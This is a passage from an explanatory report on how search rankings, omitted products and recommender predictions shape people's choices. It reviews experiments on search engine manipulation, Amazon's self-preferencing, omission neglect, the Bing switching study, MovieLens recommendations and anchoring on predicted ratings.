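Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds together the effects of two opposite manipulations, although a real search engine would favour only one candidate. It is also easy to misread as meaning that nearly half the voters changed sides, when the net gain was 15 people out of 68, or 22 percent. The measure is still useful when a group starts out evenly split. In that case, as *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* explains, VMP equals the favoured candidate's winning margin after the search. That margin is twice the net share of voters who moved.

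The most realistic of the original experiments took place in India just before a real election, with 2,150 voters and three candidates they knew. Support for the favoured candidates rose from 728 to 805 voters, a VMP of 10.6 percent. By Zweig's calculation, the rankings moved 2 to 4 percent of all the voters, depending on the candidate. The experiment had no group that saw neutral rankings, so some of those voters might have moved anyway.

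Zweig traces the headline figure of 20 percent to this Indian experiment. Epstein and Robertson reached it by leaving out people who had supported the favoured candidate and then abandoned him, on the grounds that a search engine could learn not to show them biased results. Epstein has also often quoted a figure of 80 percent, which comes from one of the many demographic groups the researchers examined, and with enough groups a few will look extreme by chance alone.

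In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung accept that the effect was real in the experiments. All 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction, which random noise would be very unlikely to produce. But participants stated their views both before and after they had to read about the candidates, so they may have assumed the researchers expected a change. The rankings were also much more lopsided than real ones. Nothing strongly in favour of the other candidate appeared until the fourth or fifth page of results.

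Later experiments with the same design have reproduced the effect, though several come from members of the original team. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and reports a shift of 39 percent in the replication. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports a VMP of 14.3 percent after one biased search, rising to 22.6 percent after three. Noticing the bias does not seem to protect people. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the 8.6 percent of participants who recognised the bias in one of the original experiments moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest.

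None of this establishes that order itself persuades people, because when the first page is full of praise for one candidate, many people never read anything else. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, removed that imbalance by giving 364 people a single page of ten results, with five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist. Some people saw the two sides mixed together, while others saw all five results from one side first. Seventy percent changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the order did not significantly affect how much they changed. The data were 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one.

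The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. Its participants also had to spend at least two minutes on the page, and they spread their clicks more evenly than ordinary searchers do, which would weaken any effect of position. Even so, the result fits the idea that people have limited attention, and that a biased ranking changes their opinions mostly by determining what they read. If so, its influence should be greatest where few people go beyond the first page.

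These may also be changes in belief rather than preference, since the Americans were learning about the two Australians for the first time. The Indian voters had more settled views, and far fewer of them changed their minds.

### Amazon's ranking of its own brands

If a high position is so valuable, an operator that also sells its own products has an obvious reason to rank them highly. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tested whether Amazon favours its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in search results. They used a browser extension to record 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers.

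For comparison, they used sponsored products, whose sellers pay for a better position. Both kinds of product appeared higher than others in the same search:

| What the comparison covers | Advantage of Amazon's brands | Advantage of sponsored products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in the same search, with no other adjustment | 6.2 places | 7.1 places | 87% |
| Products with similar prices, reviews, delivery and relevance | 3.8 places | 6.6 places | 59% |
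| The same, without special rows such as "Highly Rated" | 3.2 places | 6.0 places | 53% |
| The same as the second row, only in searches with an Amazon brand | 2.9 places | 8.3 places | 35% |
| Chance of a place in the top ten, for similar products | 2.8 points | 9.8 points | 29% |

Farronato and colleagues conclude that Amazon gives its own brands 30 to 60 percent of the prominence it gives sponsored products. Part of the unadjusted gap between Amazon's brands and others arises because Amazon's brands tend to have lower prices and more reviews, and such products rank higher whoever makes them. The popularity of well-known brands does not explain the rest. When the researchers controlled for 86 major brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, the advantage of Amazon's own brands hardly changed.

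This does not prove that Amazon harms its customers. The researchers could not see how often shoppers click on or buy each product, and Amazon may rank its brands higher because they sell well, though a product's past sales depend partly on where Amazon put it, just as the worse kettle's clicks did in the earlier example. Even a deliberate boost could help some shoppers. Amazon's brands were about 30 percent cheaper than similar products, so a shopper who sees one sooner may save time and money.

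An advantage of three or four places also matters more near the top of a list. Moving from fifth place to first would be worth much more than a similar move around 39th place, where the average result in this study appeared. On Expedia, the difference between neighbouring places was small that far down. The study only recorded what Amazon displayed, so it cannot show what people would have bought from a different list. That would take an experiment, such as a later one that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers.

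## Do people notice what has been left out?

A shopper who suspects a default can look for the ticked box, and anyone can see which kettle is at the top of a list, but nothing on the screen shows that a kettle has been left out. To notice, the shopper has to know that the kettle exists, or at least that shops usually sell that kind, and then realise that she has not seen one. People can overlook even what is on the screen, as some students in Dhingra and colleagues' donation experiment overlooked the preselected option.

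### Missing facts and arguments

Psychologists call people's insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". Most of their experiments leave out facts about a product rather than whole products. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier study in which people judged a camera from either a few good points or many. Those who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated it about as highly, and as confidently, from the short description as from the long one.

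Their explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever features are in front of them. In one test of this idea, 98 business students read a radio advertisement for a compact car that described three good features. Each student then divided 100 percentage points among features according to how much each feature should count for cars in general. Half the students had a form listing nine features, including the three from the advertisement, and the other half had a form listing only those three. Both forms also had a line for "all other attributes".

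Students with the full form gave 34.7 percent of the weight to the three advertised features and about 65 percent to everything else. Students with the short form would have put roughly 65 percent on the last line if they had kept the missing features in mind, but they put 19 percent there and gave the three features 80.8 percent. They also rated the car about 1.3 points higher on a nine-point scale.

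The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a student who spread the points evenly over every line would have given the three features 75 percent on the short form and 30 percent on the full one, close to what these students did. The layout of the form cannot so easily explain why students who had just weighed up six features that the advertisement never mentioned liked the car less.

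Knowing a subject seems to help people notice what has been left out. When 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in a bicycle, novices named 2.3 features from the comments they had read and 1.0 from a matching set they had not seen. The most knowledgeable students named 2.2 and 1.8, a gap that chance could explain, though there were only 18 of them. Seeing a second product also helps. Students rated a car less favourably when they read about it alongside another car with a longer and different list of good points, and they no longer treated the first car's features as the most important. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014) found that people are also more sensitive to missing information when they think in concrete terms.

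Even people who notice a gap may not look for the missing information. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that these people often guess instead, which makes them feel more certain. For example, a shopper who sees that the listing for an expensive kettle gives no noise level may decide that the kettle must be quiet because of its price.

People may not notice when they have read only one side of an argument. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. Some read an article with three arguments for each side, and others read only the three arguments for one side. Those who read one side rated their information as just as adequate as those who read both, and they were slightly more confident in their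 recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale).

Of the people who read the arguments on both sides, 55 percent recommended the merger. Reading only the arguments in favour raised that figure by 33 percentage points, and reading only those against lowered it by 32. When some of the one-sided readers were then shown the other arguments, about a third of them changed their recommendation. Gehlbach and colleagues report that support for the merger ended up similar to that among people who had read both sides from the start. The omission had mainly affected what people believed about the school.

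### News on Facebook in Canada

In 2023, Meta blocked news outlets from Facebook and Instagram in Canada during a public dispute with the government over the Online News Act. About three years later, *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,518 Canadians. Only 41 percent of Facebook users and 26 percent of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there.

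In an earlier survey, reported in the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *When journalism is turned off*, 33 percent of Canadians said after the block that they still used Facebook or Instagram several times a month for news about politics and current events. They may have been right, since friends and political commentators still post about current events there.

Knowing about the block is also different from noticing it. Some people will have heard about it elsewhere without missing the articles, while others may have seen less news in their feeds without knowing why. Still, if most users of a platform don't know about an omission this large and public, they seem unlikely to notice when a shop leaves out one kettle without saying so.

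### Hiding Amazon's brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested what happens when products disappear from Amazon. They recruited American adults who often shopped there and had them install a browser extension, which randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For the first group, the extension only recorded what they did. For the second, it hid Amazon's own brands from search results and most other parts of the site. For the third, it hid the same number of products at random. The remaining products moved up to fill the space, leaving no gap on the page.

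Participants first shopped for six household items, such as batteries, socks and toilet paper, and put their choices on a wish list. To give them a reason to choose things they wanted, one in three of those who finished received a product from their list, plus the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card. The extension then tracked their ordinary shopping for eight weeks, still hiding the same kinds of product. The shopping tasks were completed by 1,579 people, of whom 903 stayed to the end.

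The table covers the product categories in which Amazon had its own brands.

| Products that people chose | Nothing hidden | Amazon's brands hidden | Random products hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own brands | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Other major brands | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of reviews | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |

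People who could not see Amazon's brands chose broadly similar products. The main difference was that their choices had about a third fewer reviews. This might mean the substitutes were worse, but Amazon's brands may instead collect reviews faster because Amazon gives them better positions or asks for reviews more often.

These shoppers did not search more, open more product pages or spend a larger share of their retail browsing on other shops' sites. Amazon accounted for about 54 percent of recorded retail visits whether or not the extension was hiding Amazon's brands. Satisfaction was about the same among the 158 people who received a product from their list and rated it, though the study could have detected only a large difference with so few people.

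#### Whether shoppers noticed

The study did not establish whether anyone noticed the missing brands. The consent form had warned that the extension "may tweak" people's experience of Amazon, without saying how. The final survey asked whether shopping there had felt similar or different during the study, but the paper does not report the answers. The researchers' *Pre-Registration and Analysis Plan* (2023) did not list noticing among the planned outcomes.

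Unchanged search behavior does not show whether people noticed the omission. A shopper may notice that Amazon's batteries are missing and buy Duracell without searching further. Most participants also had little reason to miss Amazon's brands, which made up only 2.6 percent of their earlier Amazon purchases.

Any extra searching by the few people who missed the hidden Amazon brands would be hard to detect in the average. Hiding the brands shifted about 8 percent of choices from an Amazon brand to something else. If each of those choices had taken one more search, the average would have risen by only 0.08 searches per category, from 1.87 to 1.95. An increase of that size is just within the study's margin of error.

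#### The estimated cost to shoppers

To estimate what shoppers lost, Farronato and colleagues fitted a model of demand to the choices and calculated consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. In a simple model of this kind, the surplus from a set of options is

$$CS=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(\sum_k e^{u_k}\Big)$$

where *u* is the utility of each option, including buying nothing, and *α* converts utility into dollars. For the three kettles with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, plus the option of buying nothing at 0, removing the best kettle lowers the surplus by 30 percent. Removing the worst one still lowers it by 9 percent, because some shoppers will have personal reasons to like it best.

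Farronato and colleagues estimated that removing Amazon's brands would cut consumer surplus by 5.4 percent, or 17 cents per search. A revised version of the paper put the loss at 5.5 percent. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices slightly, and most of the rest from shoppers having fewer products they like. The model predicts that removing the same number of products at random would cut surplus by 3.0 percent, more than half as much as removing Amazon's brands.

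They also used the model to simulate moving Amazon's own brands down six places, since these brands appeared about six places higher than similar products. Consumer surplus fell by 0.3 percent, because shoppers who like these brands lost more from having to look further for them than other shoppers gained. Households with children and people who had bought Amazon's brands before tended to value them more.

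These figures are less certain than the results of the experiment. The researchers had no independent source of variation in prices, so they used a survey of sellers' profit margins to set shoppers' average sensitivity to price. The wish-list task did not let people buy nothing, so they estimated how often shoppers would go elsewhere from visits to other shops' websites. They also simulated only short-run changes in prices, with no new products entering the market. Fradkin has since taken a job at Amazon, and the researchers say they completed the work before he was appointed.

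After eight weeks, the experiment's final survey asked participants how much they would pay for an Amazon brand compared with a similar product. On average, they valued Amazon's version at $1.75 less when the other product cost $25. The researchers report the answers for everyone together. Comparing the groups would have shown whether preferences had shifted, with people valuing a brand less after two months without seeing it.

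### Never seen or not wanted

If a shop sells none of a certain kettle, the sales record doesn't show whether shoppers saw it and rejected it, overlooked it on the page, or never had the chance to see it. The record is also ambiguous when the kettle does sell. If 10 percent of shoppers buy it, it may be a mediocre kettle that everyone considered, or a very good one that only 20 percent considered, half of whom bought it.

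Economists can sometimes separate the two cases with price changes, using the asymmetry that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl identified. Suppose a shop has a default kettle and one rival. Only 40 percent of shoppers compare the two, and half of those pick the rival, which gives it 20 percent of sales. When the default's price rises by a dollar, 42 percent of shoppers compare the kettles and 51 percent of those pick the rival, so its share of sales rises by 1.4 percentage points.

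When the rival's price rises by a dollar instead, nobody wakes up, because the people who are asleep aren't looking at the rival. Among those already awake, the share choosing it falls from 50 to 49 percent, and the default gains only 0.4 points. With full attention the two effects would be equal, so the difference between them measures how attention responds:

$$\frac{\partial s_r}{\partial p_d}-\frac{\partial s_d}{\partial p_r}=\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial p_d}\,q$$

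Here *s* is a kettle's share of sales and *p* is its price, with *d* for the default and *r* for the rival. The share of shoppers who are awake is *μ*, and *q* is the share of those who choose the rival. Dividing the difference of about 1 point by the rival's 20 percent share shows that the share of awake shoppers grew by 5 percent, from 40 to 42 percent. Estimating how many were awake to begin with requires a further assumption, such as that everyone would wake up if the default became expensive enough.

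This method doesn't work for a kettle that the shop never displays, because its sales are zero at any price. The researcher needs a record of what was on the screen. The extension in the Amazon experiment kept one, which separates products that a shopper never had the chance to see from those she passed over. The record doesn't show whether she overlooked a product or rejected it. The welfare model assumes that she considered every product that appeared, a median of 57 per search, although participants opened fewer than two product pages per category. It therefore probably counts some inattention as dislike.

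Hiding products at random also helped Farronato and colleagues measure how much a product's position affects its appeal. When the extension removed a product, those below it moved up regardless of their quality. The researchers compared each product's original position with the one the shopper saw. They estimated that about half the link between rank and appeal came from position itself, and the other half from Amazon placing better products higher.

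### Gaps in a recommender's own records

A recommender's operator knows what the system displayed, so it can tell an unseen kettle from a rejected one. But it still has no record of how people would have responded to the unseen kettle. If the system displays the kettle at random to a known fraction of visitors, the operator can estimate its appeal, *a*, by reweighting the clicks:

$$\hat{a}=\frac{\text{clicks}}{N\times p}$$

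where *N* is the number of visits and *p* is the chance that the system shows the kettle on each one. With 10,000 visits and a 1 percent chance, about 100 people see it. If 12 of them click, the estimate is 12 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A smaller chance of display makes the estimate less precise, and when the chance is zero there is nothing to estimate from.

This makes it much harder for a recommender to correct underrating an item than overrating it. When the system overrates a kettle, many people see it and ignore it, and its score falls. But if the system underrates a kettle so badly that nobody sees it, no new data arrive to raise the score. The operator could use data from similar kettles, but only by assuming that people would respond to this one the same way. The Taobao experiment by Fan and colleagues avoided the problem only for videos that the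 system had already scored highly.

### The case for leaving things out

Most omissions are probably harmless, and many are useful. Shoppers in the Amazon experiment saw an average of 89 products in the search results for each category. Hiding Amazon's brands removed about eight of them, and people found similar products with no measurable extra effort. Someone buying batteries gains little from seeing every pack, and leaving out near-duplicates would save her time.

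Some people can find what a system hides. In the same experiment, the group who could not see Amazon's brands in search results still chose them for about 2 percent of their products. The extension did not remove Amazon's brands from past orders or existing wish lists, so a shopper who already knew what she wanted could find it there. Among people in Canada who knew about the news block, Lavigne and colleagues found that 45 percent visited news websites directly and 36 percent used a news app, while about a quarter had not changed their habits or had disengaged from news.

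Those figures describe only the people who knew about the block. Most Facebook users did not, so they had no particular reason to look for news elsewhere. People who follow the news closely may also have been more likely to hear about the block and to visit news sites anyway. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that Canadian outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram after a year, and that gains on other social media did not make up for it. That figure does not count people who went straight to a news site.

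Recommendations may also make people less likely to look around. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018), a field experiment with 80 people, found that suggesting pages whenever someone opened a new browser tab greatly reduced exploratory browsing. Convenient recommendations can therefore leave people with fewer chances to find what those recommendations omit.

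How much an omission harms shoppers depends largely on which alternatives remain. Amazon's brands are mostly in established categories with many close substitutes, and Farronato and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to products such as designer handbags or specialist cameras. Even among household goods, the estimated loss ranged from very little for umbrellas to more than 10 percent in some categories. A shopper who sees 81 batteries instead of 89 can still compare plenty of them, but can't compare kettles if a chatbot mentions only one.

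## Do people come to like what a system puts in front of them?

A shopper who never sees a kettle can't find out whether she would like it. If a system shows it to her, how much she seems to like it may change in several ways, only some of which would be changes in taste. She may use it and discover that it is better than she thought. She may expect more of it before trying it, because the system recommended it. And when someone asks how much she likes it, the system's score may raise or lower her answer.

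### Paying Google users to try Bing

A search engine is an experience good, a product whose quality people learn mainly by using it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google users would like Microsoft's search engine, Bing, if they tried it. In spring 2024 they recruited American adults who searched on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met all the researchers' conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96 percent of them used Google.

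The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Had people choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Two weeks of Bing | Offered money to use Bing for 14 days, then had people choose again | 22% |
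| Changed default | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing, so having to choose made almost no difference. If many people had wanted Bing but never got around to changing their settings, more would have switched when the survey walked them through the steps. Most Google users preferred Google, or thought they did.

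Using Bing for two weeks changed some Google users' minds about it. When offered $10 to do at least 90 percent of their searches on Bing for that period, 58 percent switched. The researchers promised to remind them how to switch back, so that nobody would refuse for fear of getting stuck. When the two weeks ended, those who had switched had to choose again, this time without payment. Of these, 33 percent kept Bing, and most of them were still using it six weeks later. The active-choice group had faced the same choice without having used Bing, so the difference between the groups comes from the experience of using it.

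In the changed-default group, 81 percent accepted the money. Nobody asked them to choose again after the two days, and they slowly drifted back to Google. Among those who had accepted, Bing's share had dropped to 66 percent a week later, 60 percent by the end of the second week and 46 percent when the experiment ended after two months.

### Preference and inertia

Some of the 46 percent who stayed with Bing had come to prefer it, but about as many had never switched back for other reasons. When the researchers surveyed some of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

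Comparing the groups gives a similar split. After four weeks, Bing had 40 percent of searches in the changed-default group and 22 percent in the group that had to choose again. If people in both groups had come to like Bing equally, about 22 of the 40 points would reflect preference and the other 18 inertia. This is only a rough guide, because more people accepted the two-day offer and it required much less use of Bing.

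Allcott and colleagues also built a model of the decision, which they later use to simulate competition remedies. In simplified form, a Google user who is paying attention switches to Bing if

$$\Delta q+\Delta\chi-c>0$$

Here Δ*q* is how much better she believes Bing's quality to be than Google's, which is usually a negative number. Δ*χ* is her personal taste for Bing over Google, and *c* is the cost of switching, spread over the time she will use it. Some people never pay attention and keep whatever they have. If *φ* is their share of the population, Bing's share among people whose browser starts with Google is

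$$s=(1-\varphi)\,P(\Delta q+\Delta\chi-c>0)$$

The researchers estimate that switching costs were worth less than a cent, but that 34 percent of people were permanently inattentive. A typical user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed a payment of $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterward. That 21-cent difference (margin of error 4 to 58 cents) seems too small to explain why a third of those who switched stayed with Bing.

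A gain of 21 cents in how much people valued two weeks of Bing was enough to change some people's preference because many barely cared which search engine they used. An offer of $1 to switch gave Bing 31 percent of searches, while $25 raised this only to 74 percent. Someone who had valued two weeks of Google at 10 cents more than two weeks of Bing would now prefer Bing, but someone who would need $10 to switch would still prefer Google.

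#### What changed with use

The model cannot show whether people's tastes changed, because it assumes that Δ*χ* stays fixed and attributes any gain from use to Δ*q*. The researchers' exit survey is more informative. Among people who had chosen to keep Bing after two weeks, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it; respondents could give both answers. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the two answers have different implications. People who found Bing better than expected had corrected a belief. For people who got used to it, Bing itself may have become more valuable, though this could be because they had learned skills such as where to look on the page.

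People's ratings of the two search engines changed too. Among 156 people who had accepted the $10 offer, the average rating rose from −1.43 to about −0.90 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). On average, they still thought Google was better, but by less.

Some of this improvement doesn't look like learning. Bing's rating for privacy rose by 0.47 points, more than its rating for the relevance of its links (0.28), even though two weeks of searching reveals little about how a company handles personal data. People may have come to like Bing more in general, perhaps because people sometimes come to prefer what they have already chosen. The researchers did not repeat these questions in the other groups, so we can't rule out that people gave more favorable answers because they had been paid to try Bing.

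The quality of Bing's results does not seem to have been the main reason people stayed. In another part of the experiment, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page for some of those who accepted $10. These people clicked on the top result much less often, and their overall rating of Bing rose by only about 0.16 points instead of 0.54. Yet Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points.

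The researchers also ran a small version of the experiment in the opposite direction. Of the 65 Bing users in the final sample, about half made an active choice and the rest were offered $10 to use Google for two weeks. Google ended up with 18 percent of searches in the active-choice group and 16 percent in the other, so experience with Google had no detectable effect. Most Bing users had probably used Google before, so we would expect this result whether use changes preferences by teaching people about products they don't know or by making those products familiar.

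The participants were people who take online surveys for money. They were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and may have been unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The payments affected how many people tried Bing but cannot easily explain why so many kept it after the payments stopped.

### Familiarity without information

Psychologists use the term "mere exposure" for the idea that people can come to like something just by encountering it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing useful about it. The classic work on this is by Robert Zajonc, from 1968. If this also happens with recommender systems, a music service could make people fonder of a singer by showing them her name often enough.

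The Bing experiment cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, because people who used Bing for two weeks also learned about it. A clean test would vary only how often people saw an item, without giving them new information about it, and then measure how much they liked it. The MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues comes closer, since it included films that people saw without any recommendation.

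### Seeing a film and getting a recommendation

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that predicts how users will rate films but does not show the films themselves. For each user, researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into trios with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each trio to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set.

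Only films from the recommendation set could appear among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page. Each time she returned to the site, a survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films from the recommendation and exposure-only sets. She said how she expected to rate each film and how certain she was. The survey left out films from the control set.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. They watched 1.2 percent of the control films. Exposure alone raised that to 1.4 percent, and recommendation raised it further to 3.2 percent. People were therefore more than twice as likely to watch a film that MovieLens recommended as one that had only appeared in the survey.

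These figures depend on how the researchers counted viewings, since the site cannot track what people watch. Their looser measure counted any film the user newly rated. The stricter one counted a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unwatched or gave a recent viewing date.

| Films compared | Measure of viewing | Control films watched | Added by exposure | Further added by recommendation |
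|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trios with at least one film that the user saw in the experiment | Strict | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| The same trios | Loose | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| All 750 films | Strict | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| All 750 films | Loose | 0.7% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

On the looser measure, exposure had nearly as large an effect as recommendation in the first set of trios. The stricter measure is more convincing, because seeing a poster in a survey may prompt someone to rate a film she saw years ago. Recommendation had the larger effect on both measures.

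None of this is much evidence about mere exposure in the psychologists' sense. Users saw a poster in the survey a few times at most, and the researchers measured whether they watched the film, not whether they liked it more. Exposure could have led users to watch a film simply by adding it to the films they considered.

#### Did recommendations change beliefs?

Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations have an additional effect because they give people information. Users watched more of the films they expected to enjoy. Each extra star in the expected rating went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the chance of watching, and the chance was about 3 points lower for the films users were most uncertain about than for those they were least uncertain about. Recommendations also led users to look for information themselves, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page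 by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2 percent. Exposure alone had no effect on whether they opened the page.

The direct evidence on beliefs is weaker. On average, recommending a film did not make people more certain about it or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Their expected rating moved closer only for films they had been unsure about. Even for users who began most uncertain, the gap narrowed by only about a twentieth of a star. If an extra star goes with a 1-point higher chance of watching, that would add about 0.05 points, far less than the 1.8 points the researchers are trying to explain.

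The surveys may have missed the largest changes in belief, because someone persuaded by a recommendation to watch a film no longer had an expectation to report in the next survey. But films on the home page also had an advantage besides information, because users saw them while deciding what to watch, with details and a trailer a click away, whereas the survey offered only a poster. Some of the 1.8 points could come from seeing the films at a better time.

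The figures so far come from the 2022 version of the study. In a later version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) again conclude that information has a stronger influence than exposure. They add that recommendations influence what people watch through their beliefs, particularly among less experienced users, who presumably have more to learn.

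Whichever explanation is right, the results give no sign that users' tastes in films changed. On average, people's ratings after watching a film matched the ratings they had expected to give, so they seem to have had a good idea of what they liked. The researchers also found evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar ones, but found no such effect from recommendations.

### When a predicted rating changes the viewer's own

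People's judgements tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether predicted ratings have this effect even on people who have watched a programme and can judge it for themselves. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and asked them to rate it out of five. Most participants also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had made it up and chosen at random whether to show 1.5 or 4.5 stars.

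| When people saw the prediction and how the researchers described the system | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, with no warning | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, with no warning | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with a warning that the system was at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

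People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The 0.70-star gap in the top row corresponds to a *d* of 0.71, a medium-to-large effect. Low predictions seemed to shift ratings more than high ones. The average of 2.78 after a low prediction was significantly below 3.22, but the average of 3.48 after a high prediction was not significantly above it.

We can write the effect as

$$r=r_0+k(p-r_0)$$

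where *p* is the prediction, *r*₀ is the rating a person would have given without it, *r* is the rating she gives and *k* is the strength of the pull. The two predictions were 3 stars apart and the ratings 0.70 stars apart, so *k* is about 0.23. In other words, people moved nearly a quarter of the way towards a number that the researchers had invented.

This can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a system predicts 4.5 stars for an episode that viewers would have given 3.22, its error is 1.28 stars. If the prediction raises their rating to 3.48, the measured error falls by a fifth, to 1.02 stars, although the system is no better at predicting what people like. The system also uses the inflated rating as data for its next predictions.

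Further experiments used altered predictions from a working recommender system for television programmes, and ratings of jokes. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal article on this research, reports that people's ratings moved in proportion to the size of the alteration. It also reports that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as evidence. The gap was smaller after a warning in the first experiment, but that result, taken alone, could be due to chance.

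#### A changed preference or a changed answer

The journal article concludes that viewers' preference ratings are malleable, but the timing of the predictions suggests that they changed people's ratings rather than their enjoyment of the episode. Predictions shown after the episode shifted ratings almost as much as those shown before it, and the difference was not statistically significant. A prediction shown afterward cannot have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues themselves conclude that anchoring probably happens while people are working out their rating.

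Whether this counts as a change in preference depends on what people thought before they answered. If a viewer had already decided that the episode was worth three stars, the prediction only distorted her report. But she may have had no settled opinion until the rating scale appeared, much as Dhingra and colleagues suggest that people often work out their preferences while choosing. In that case, the prediction helped form the preference itself, at least for the moment. Her rating would be the same in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by asking her again later, with no prediction on the screen.

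#### Paying more for a song

People pay nothing to rate a song, so they may give the rating little thought. The same team therefore studied how much people would pay for digital songs, in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*. The three experiments involved 169 students in total, according to The Lowdown Blog (2018). In the first, the researchers showed students star ratings that supposedly reflected their tastes but were actually random. Each extra star raised the amount students were willing to pay by 10 to 15 percent, the University of Minnesota's Carlson School reports.

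The researchers found similar effects when they altered genuine recommendations. In the last experiment, students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, and the stars still influenced them. This is harder to explain as a sensible use of information, since the students had just heard the music themselves. But a student who has heard only a short sample may be unsure how much she will enjoy the song after many listens, and she might reasonably give some weight to a system that seemed to know her tastes.

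#### Other tests of anchoring

Adomavicius and colleagues describe an earlier study that found the same pattern with films people had already seen. When users saw no prediction, they rated films much as they had in the past. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their old rating, their new rating tended to move in that direction. Since they were recalling the films, the prediction may have affected their memory of how much they had enjoyed them.

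Adomavicius and colleagues have since compared personalised predictions with the average ratings that shops commonly display (*Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*) and looked for ways of displaying ratings that reduce the bias (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, 2019). Follow-ups by the same team are less reassuring than replications by other researchers. The basic finding is plausible because the earlier film study reported it and the team found it with television programmes, jokes and songs. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain, since shoppers usually see a predicted rating alongside prices, reviews and other products.

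### Changed tastes or better information

A recommendation can make people better or worse off without changing their tastes. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, ran a large online experiment on when ratings help people choose. When people agreed about which product was better, ratings steered them towards it and left them better off. When tastes differed, algorithmic recommendations helped but ordinary ratings did not, since a product that pleases most buyers may not suit the next one.

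Sellers can also profit from giving people worse information. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a seller that recommends its product even to some picky customers whom it does not suit. Suppose a kettle suits 60 out of 100 picky shoppers, and the shop recommends it to those 60 and to 10 of the others. A shopper who gets the recommendation has a six in seven chance of being suited by the kettle, so it makes sense for her to follow it. Ten people end up with a kettle that does not suit them, but the recommendation has not changed what they want.

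The MovieLens results fit the idea that recommendations give people better information without changing their tastes. The site had no films to sell, and its recommendations led people to find out more about films that were likely to suit them. The made-up star ratings gave people worse information, because they were random and unrelated to how much anyone had enjoyed an episode. Their effect would count as a change in preference only if people had no settled opinion to begin with, and even then the experiments measured it only soon after people saw the rating.

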